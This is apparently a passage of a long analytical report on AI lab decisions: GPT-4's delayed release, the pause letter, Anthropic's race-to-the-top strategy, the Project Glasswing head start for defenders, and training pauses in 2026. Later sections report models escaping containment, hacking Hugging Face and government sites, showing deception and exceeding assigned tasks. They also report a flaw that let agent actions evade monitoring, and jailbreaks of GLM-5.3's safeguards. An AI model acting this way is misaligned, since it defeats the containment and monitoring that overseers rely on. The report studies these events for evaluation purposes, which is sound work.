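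The safety work produced measurable results. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and it gave toxic replies 0.73% of the time on one test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Those figures compare two different models, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the delay.

The testing also had gaps. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early versions of GPT-4 to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. The testers found the model ineffective at this, but they could not train it further for the task and didn't have the final version. They called their testing "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in FAS's *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February, so some members of the public were using the model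 weeks before its official release.

OpenAI also tried to predict what a longer delay would do. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how changes in the timing, publicity and marketing of GPT-4 would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI released the model without the further delay.

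This was an unusually serious attempt to estimate a counterfactual in advance, but outsiders can't score it. OpenAI's summary gives no probabilities, doesn't list the signs that the forecasters were predicting and sets no dates for checking them. Publishing those details would have solved only half of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave these answers to the question of whether a rival would match GPT-4 within a year:

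- 70% if OpenAI launches in March
- 50% if OpenAI waits six more months

The predicted effect of waiting is the difference, −20 percentage points. A standard way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). If a rival did match GPT-4 in time, the first answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, where 0 is perfect. The second can't be scored, because OpenAI didn't wait. A forecaster with an excellent score on the first answer could still be badly wrong about the second, and therefore about the effect of waiting.

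Good scores on many forecasts of the first kind would still be a reason to take the others more seriously. The forecasts also help in judging whether the decision was wise, because OpenAI had them before the launch. They mean that OpenAI knew it was accepting more acceleration, but they don't show that it should have waited, since more delay also had downsides.

OpenAI had, in a sense, already tried the forecasters' other suggestion, keeping quiet about a launch. It introduced ChatGPT with a jargon-heavy blog post, and Roose reports that Altman asked Brockman to delete a tweet boasting of two million users. ChatGPT took off anyway. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when anyone can try the new ability.

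### The pause that never happened

GPT-4 prompted a demand for a much broader delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

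The letter may still have had an effect. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published six months later, credits it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and links the debate that followed to the White House commitments and to faster work on regulation abroad. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its own cause by alienating developers. The main problem with both views is that the letter appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, when AI was already in the news everywhere, so timing alone can't separate the letter's influence from that of the products it was about. Records of officials citing the letter when they planned the commitments or the British summit would be stronger evidence.

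### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei thinks Anthropic's example spreads to its rivals partly through recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure.

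Rivals' recruitment records could confirm this, but they are private. The public evidence is mostly about who adopted what, and when.

| Practice | Who moved first | What others did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 | Imitation, government pressure and a common source |
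| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same within hours | Imitation, at least of the promise |
| Very strict biological safeguards | Anthropic | Some rivals use the strictness to win customers | Competition works against imitation |
| Support for limits on chip exports | Anthropic among the supporters | OpenAI stopped supporting them | No sign of imitation |

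The evaluators are the clearest case. Amodei made his proposal on 12 September 2026. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Altman's reply from the same day, which called it "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Altman named both Amodei and the idea, so there is little doubt that the proposal prompted his promise. A White House accord later recommended similar steps, which gives OpenAI a second reason to keep the promise and will make it harder to tell how much Anthropic influenced the result.

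The safety policies are a weaker case. The British government had asked for them, and the evaluator now called METR had been promoting the idea to several companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to the same people, OpenAI might have published its policy without Anthropic's example, perhaps a little later.

The last two rows are evidence against the theory. Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its position on chip exports. Anthropic has also loosened its commitments under competitive pressure. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policies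 had always neglected everyday harms.

Companies copy each other's products at least as readily as their precautions. Reuters' sources said that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding agent, Codex, after an update to Anthropic's Claude Code proved popular in late 2025. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that rivals copy a company's racing as well as its good example on safety.

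A mathematical model of the race suggests that example alone will achieve only part of what a common rule would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have built. They get through the most dangerous period in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. The exact figures depend on the model's calibration, including an assumption that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, but they illustrate how a race to the top could have a real effect that is still much too small.

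### Costly decisions and Claude 3

Amodei's October 2026 list of nine costly decisions covers only the previous year, so it doesn't include holding back the first Claude. It does include holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, supporting California's AI safety law, and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. These are costly signals in the sense of *Decoding Intentions*, and Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial. But a race to the top depends on how other companies respond, and for most of the nine there is no evidence that any rival followed. California's law is different because it binds rivals whether or not they choose to follow Anthropic's example. If Anthropic's support was decisive, that one decision may have changed rivals' behaviour more than all the examples Anthropic set.

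Calvin's list is mainly about Anthropic going faster, including a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. Calvin also objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since qualified this view, writing that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

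People had argued about the same issue in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors. Several people in the AI safety community believed that the company had promised to stay just behind the leaders, building strong models for research but not releasing any that advanced the frontier. The 2022 delay seemed to fit that policy. One participant in a forum discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* wrote that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had said Amodei committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier", and that others had got a similar impression from senior staff in private, but that nobody could produce quotations.

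If Anthropic did make a promise, it did little to bind the company, because a company faces few consequences for breaking a commitment it never published. People who took the 2022 delay as a sign of how Anthropic would always behave were relying on more than it had publicly agreed to.

Claude 3 probably had little effect on the race. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, and Google had already published results for a comparable model, so OpenAI had reasons to hurry anyway. OpenAI's internal release schedules from before and after Claude 3's launch could show whether it moved any releases forward, and whether it cut safety testing short to do so.

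The timing matters for Anthropic's strategy because it gives little support to the claim that Anthropic had to take the lead to make other companies safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their safety policies when Anthropic was still behind or only just catching up. If they were copying Anthropic, it influenced them without having the lead. If they were responding to governments and METR, their policies are not evidence for the race to the top.

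## Did giving defenders Claude Mythos first make software safer?

Anthropic kept the first version of Claude to itself in 2022. Four years later it held back a far more dangerous model, but let selected defenders use it first. Anthropic had Mythos-class models by February 2026. On 7 April it announced that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to use the model for defence before attackers had anything like it. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

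One of Anthropic's main reasons for avoiding a general release was that the model could build exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The company released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, but the government's export controls soon interrupted access for 19 days.

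### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it gave no total for repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't count those repairs.

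The clearest result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) puts the effort at roughly two months for more than 100 developers. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably had the repairs within weeks. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and other applications, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. *Project Glasswing* (Cloudflare, 2026) says the company repaired the flaws that needed action but doesn't give their number.

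Anthropic publishes fuller figures for its related search of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. The table combines the May update, the dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) quoted the next day, and the latest dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
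|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (91% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so it is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. The quality of the reports seems to vary. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*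 (2026). But pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2 almost alone, received 372 reports at once and found no false alarms.

The patch rate is low partly because many reports are recent, but that can't fully explain it. Even if all 629 patches went to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, about 60% of those older flaws would still have no known patch. The true unpatched share may be somewhat lower, since some reports were duplicates and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

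A patch protects only the people who install it. In October the research group Epoch AI published an experiment (listed on its *Open-weight models* page) in which a freely downloadable model used Firefox patches to build working exploits before users had received the update. The number of patches installed would therefore be a better measure than the number released, but nobody has that number.

Large suppliers seem to have fixed many more flaws than usual. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws published by 21 major organisations, which usually publish a flaw when a fix is ready. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had started a similar programme, and the publicity may have prompted more people to look for bugs, so we can't attribute the whole rise to Project Glasswing.

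### Using the model and withholding it

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided to give some defenders the model in April and to keep it from everyone else. To judge the first decision, we need to imagine that nobody outside the company used the model until June, and to judge the second, that everybody got it in April.

Almost all the figures above concern the first decision. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, Mozilla could still have found its 271 flaws, and defenders outside the programme would have found others. But attackers would have been searching the same software at the same time. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't measure what withholding the model achieved.

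Claude Mythos clearly helped, though it's hard to say how much better it was than the alternatives. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, but it may also have assigned fewer people to the work. Other companies' models found a fair number of the same bugs when Cloudflare ran them through the same process, but they usually couldn't establish whether an attacker could exploit those bugs. Anthropic's customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November, largely because the customers were fixing their own code.

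The benefit of withholding the model depends on a much smaller set of flaws:

net benefit = N × s × h − C

Here N is the number of flaws that attackers would have found with the model, s is the share of those flaws that defenders fixed in time only because of the head start, h is the harm per flaw, and C is the harm to defenders who were left out. "In time" means that users installed the repair before anyone exploited the flaw.

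Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would have found 200 flaws, each causing $5 million of harm. With the head start, defenders fix 30% of them in time. If everyone had received the model at once, defenders would still have fixed 20% in time, so s is only 10%. Organisations without access suffer $40 million of harm that they could have prevented with the model. The net benefit is then

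200 × (0.30 − 0.20) × $5 million − $40 million = $60 million

An evaluator who credited the head start with all of the timely repairs would calculate a benefit of $260 million. If the head start raised the share of timely repairs by only four percentage points, the net benefit would be zero.

This calculation leaves out the 10,000 flaws in the headline, because repairing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no attacks. The evidence is mixed on how many of the flaws Mythos found would also have been found by attackers. Cloudflare's experience suggests that different models often find the same bugs, which makes it more likely that attackers would have found them too. But Mythos still found many more bugs in radare2 after pancake had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool reported.

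The formula also leaves out attacks that the delay merely postponed, which an evaluator should count separately from flaws that defenders closed for good.

### How long the head start lasted

As with GPT-2, the head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. A rival model with strong safeguards is less useful to them than one they can download and modify, so the table gives several possible end dates. It counts the head start from the announcement on 7 April, although some partners had started weeks earlier.

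| What attackers could get | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5, nearly as capable, with safeguards | By 30 April | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's own public model, with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight, with weak safeguards | About 28 August | About 20 weeks |
| An open-weight equal, if Epoch AI's estimated lag holds | October or November | 6 to 7 months |

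In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. That was true of the models' abilities, but whether attackers benefited depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

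GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate for the model that ended defenders' head start. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance.

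Epoch AI's October estimate is less alarming. Across a range of tests, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, in early 2026. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview then, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that earlier open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Counting four to seven months from April, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November.

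Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to stress the danger of a Chinese rival model that anyone can download. But by saying that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up, it also admitted that the head start was over. Defenders probably had about five months before attackers could get a similar model without effective safeguards, or six or seven if Epoch AI's broader measure is the better guide. Anthropic had expected such models to become widespread 6 to 12 months after May, according to a summary in jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026).

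The nine weeks before June matter because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough. From June to August, the safeguards kept attackers away, so an evaluator should not credit the delay alone for all five months of protection.

Many open-source projects made little use of the time. In September, just after GLM-5.3's weights became public, VulnCheck (2026) found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 2,096 that maintainers knew about but had not fixed. The ledger seems to undercount fixes, since in November it showed 217 while the dashboard showed 629. But even if the true number of fixes in September was three times the ledger's count, about three-quarters of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

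### Attacks before and after June

If withholding the model prevented attacks, we might expect attacks to increase once similar models became available. VulnCheck, a security company, tracks flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 new ones between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period.

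Attackers did not clearly get faster either. About 200 flaws had known exploitation within 31 days of publication, similar to the two previous years. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but the jump in publications could explain this. When more flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be new too, even if attackers work no faster.

The data end in June, when the public first got a Mythos-class model. No count using the same method covers the second half of the year, so a proper comparison of attacks before and after the release isn't yet possible. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the shutdown and the releases of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 all happened within a few months of one another.

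The scattered later evidence shows no wave of attacks. By November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and knew of only two that had been exploited. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year still added to existing methods rather than replacing them with autonomous ones.

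GPT-2 probably caused little harm because it was too weak. Weakness doesn't explain the month or two of quiet after GLM-5.3, since in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by combining at least three previously unknown flaws. Criminals may instead have had easier ways to make money, or needed longer to learn how to use the new models. Defenders may also have repaired the most valuable targets in time. Some attacks probably went unnoticed or left no sign of which model the attacker had used. Such a short quiet period is only weak evidence for any of these explanations.

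The May update describes one attack that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop. Criminals had taken over a customer's e-mail account and tried to arrange a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank could have stopped them just as well if everyone had had the model, so this case is evidence for using Mythos but not for withholding it.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Since the attack data can't settle the question, a simulation may help show when a head start should work. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) treats a model's release as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders a chosen number of weeks before attackers, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weeks.

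Each week, each side attempts one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or learn about the flaw from the shipped patch. The attacker can then do damage each week in proportion to the share of users still unprotected. The laboratory wants to limit the harm to defenders, but it also loses something with each week of delay.

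A better model raises the weekly chance that a step succeeds. Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five different security experts and estimate the chances from test results. For Mythos Preview, the estimates averaged 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For Opus 4.6, they averaged 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for building an exploit.

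A step with a 31% chance each week takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Adding up the steps shows why the head start matters in the simulation:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Average time until the attacker has an exploit | Average time until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender; the attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

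When both sides have the new model, the attacker usually finishes first because it has fewer steps to complete, but the order reverses if only the defender has the model. Improving the shared model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview therefore barely helps the defender in the simulation, and attacks become more frequent.

With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, compared with releasing the model to everyone. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. In 150 repeats of the one-flaw calculation, with the estimated chances varied at random, some head start was best 95% of the time, but the size of the benefit differed more than fivefold between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

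The general conclusion is more reliable than the 168-day figure. The best head start gets shorter as the cost to the laboratory of each week of delay rises. The researchers had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the middle. Some other assumptions are deliberately unrealistic. For example, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders can't, and the attacker cares only about doing damage, which makes attacks more frequent than they would really be.

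Two omissions matter more for judging Project Glasswing. The analysis includes only one defender, so nobody can be left out, and the term C from the earlier formula is missing. It also leaves out rival laboratories. A head start of 168 days from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, but GLM-5.3's weights were available in late August, and Anthropic couldn't have prevented that by waiting longer.

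The simulation also assumes that the defender keeps working on each flaw until it ships a patch. This assumption fits Mozilla much better than a volunteer with 372 reports. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for patching a serious flaw doesn't show that the assumption holds, because it can include only patched flaws, and in May that was 75 of 530. In the simulation, the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch had the most influence on attacks and on the defender's losses, so the estimated benefit could be much too high for open-source software.

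### What older disclosure rules suggest

Responsible disclosure, the practice that OpenAI borrowed for GPT-2, raises the same question of how long a head start should last. If researchers keep a flaw secret indefinitely, the software's maker may never fix it. Landolt and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, in which the best policy lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. The maker gets a deadline, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to hurry. The industry now usually allows 90 days.

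Data support the idea that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But patches can attract attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang, used decoy computers to count attacks and found that patching a previously secret flaw set off a burst of attacks, which then gradually declined.

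These findings suggest that a head start works best when there is a deadline and users install fixes quickly. Anthropic's policy includes the 90-day deadline, but in July Garrity complained that more than 150 findings had passed it without the company publishing anything. By November, Anthropic was publishing details of flaws whose deadline had passed. Firmer deadlines might have hurried companies with staff to spare, but they would have done less to speed up volunteers, who lacked time more than motivation.

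The older research also gives a reason to doubt that finding flaws makes software safer. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities substantially improves software quality. If a program contains thousands of flaws, removing a few hundred leaves attackers plenty of others. Mythos may be different because it can search a whole program much more thoroughly than the researchers of 2005 could. If so, later, better models should find far fewer serious flaws in software that defenders have already searched.

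### Favoured partners, publicity and slow repairs

Critics object that Anthropic chose who would be protected first. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Early access may have given partners that are security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, an advantage over their competitors.

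The best reply is that many other people use the partners' software. A repair to Windows or Linux protects anyone who installs it, so when access is limited, starting with widely used software is a sensible way to protect the most people. Anthropic itself also searched open-source projects for flaws, and it later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But a hospital that wrote its own booking system gained nothing from repairs to other booking systems, and it couldn't use Mythos to check its own code. For such organisations the disadvantage did not end completely in June, because safeguards against hacking also block some legitimate security work. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

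Others think the publicity exaggerated the danger. Garrity calls AI's hacking abilities overhyped relative to the evidence so far, because attackers had exploited only 1.3% of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. But Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Epoch's analysis, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The two views are compatible, because a model can be much more capable than its predecessors before criminals make much use of models like it.

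Publicity might also have encouraged rivals to build similar models. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access, much as the students who copied GPT-2 had challenged OpenAI's restrictions. But Z.ai may have been planning such a model anyway, and a record of when it began work would be better evidence than its marketing. Z.ai's own two-week delay could equally be a sign that Anthropic's caution was spreading, though GLM-5.3's weak safeguards suggest the delay achieved little.

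The security expert Bruce Schneier had a different complaint about the May update, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic's ledger partly solves this problem by including a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the full description once the company publishes it. A match shows that Anthropic didn't change the description after recording the fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the flaw was dangerous.

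The most serious objection is that repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's figures. KIberblick replied that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers, and that the open-source figures leave out everything the partners fixed in their own products. That is a good reason not to call the whole programme a failure, but it doesn't help the open-source projects. Some of their maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

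A longer head start would have helped those maintainers little without more people to write and test the repairs. In April, Anthropic offered free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company could not have known exactly how many flaws Mythos would find, but its April announcement listed sorting through reports and automating patches among the problems to solve.

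## What did the training pauses and cancelled release of 2026 achieve?

Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first because outsiders might misuse it. In the summer of 2026, developers also had to deal with models that took unauthorised actions during training or testing, some against real companies and websites. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four training halts or delays, and OpenAI cancelled a release.

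| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause: two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Stronger containment and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic's pause: several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Its other training | None announced beforehand |
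| OpenAI's second pause: September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Products, including new releases | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: dropped 28 September | A release planned for October | Earlier GPT-6 models | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic's delay: November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects | Enough progress on safety and security by January |

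### Triggers and repairs

OpenAI's first pause followed the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which also affected four other services (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job before restarting it. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it isolated risky jobs and expanded its monitoring to all training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

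Some work stopped for longer than two weeks, including OpenAI's largest planned training run, which was still on hold when the company announced the pause. Much other work never stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The company strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful use and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

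*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. It paused after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, to fix the problems, Anthropic built a system that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a human, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, but that started in April, so the pause didn't cause it.

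OpenAI's second pause shows that timing can mislead an evaluator about why a pause happened. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. But in October, OpenAI said the trigger was a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

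During this pause, OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. The company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

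When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. No incident prompted the delay. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) correctly reported that training was delayed by at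 least six weeks.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated the two decisions as one and described the six-week delay as a delay to the public release. An evaluator has to assess them separately because they could affect different outcomes. The hold on releases could have prevented attacks by outsiders in November, but the training delay could not, because nobody can misuse a model before it exists.

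### Did the first repairs fail?

OpenAI's September incident came within weeks of its first round of repairs. The repairs may have been inadequate, but better monitoring may also have caught something that OpenAI would previously have missed, or newer models may have been better at escaping. The number of incidents a company finds depends on all three:

incidents found = attempts × share that succeed × share that the company detects

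As an invented example, suppose models make 20 escape attempts a month. Before the repairs, 20% succeed and the company detects a quarter of those, so it finds one of four escapes. The repairs cut the success rate to 10% and raise detection to 75%. The company now finds 1.5 escapes a month, although the true number has halved to two. If a stronger model then doubles the success rate, the company finds three a month, even though the repairs still prevent half of the escapes that would otherwise occur.

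Better detection explains part of the bad news that autumn. OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. The government website incidents also dated from the summer. An action that a model took in July isn't evidence that OpenAI's August repairs failed, even if the company disclosed it in late September.

But the internet access in September was a new event and does count against the repairs. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its network controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet, yet a few weeks later a configuration error was enough. OpenAI was still moving jobs to the new system in August, so the repair might have been unfinished rather than badly designed. Either way, the company had restarted some training before its containment was reliable.

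OpenAI's monitoring was weak to begin with. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. Their review, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), covered the system as of 21 July, so it doesn't show how well the August repairs worked. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

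Growing capability may also have contributed. Extra persistence like GPT-6.1's would make a model keep trying after a restriction stopped it. However, this evidence is about one model and doesn't show that persistence caused the September incident.

### Regression to the mean

The September incident was much less serious than the one in July. The model gained limited access, and OpenAI says it contained the problem. A milder incident would have been likely even without the August repairs, so the difference is weak evidence that the repairs helped.

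Companies pause after their worst months, so the next month will tend to look better whether or not the pause did anything. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result tends to be followed by one closer to the average, because the bad luck that usually contributed to it is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose a company has one incident a month on average, the incidents are independent, and it pauses whenever a month brings three or more. If the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 8% of months will trigger a pause, and those months will average 3.3 incidents. The following month will still average one. A comparison of the months before and after each pause would therefore show incidents falling by 70% on average, even if the repairs achieved nothing.

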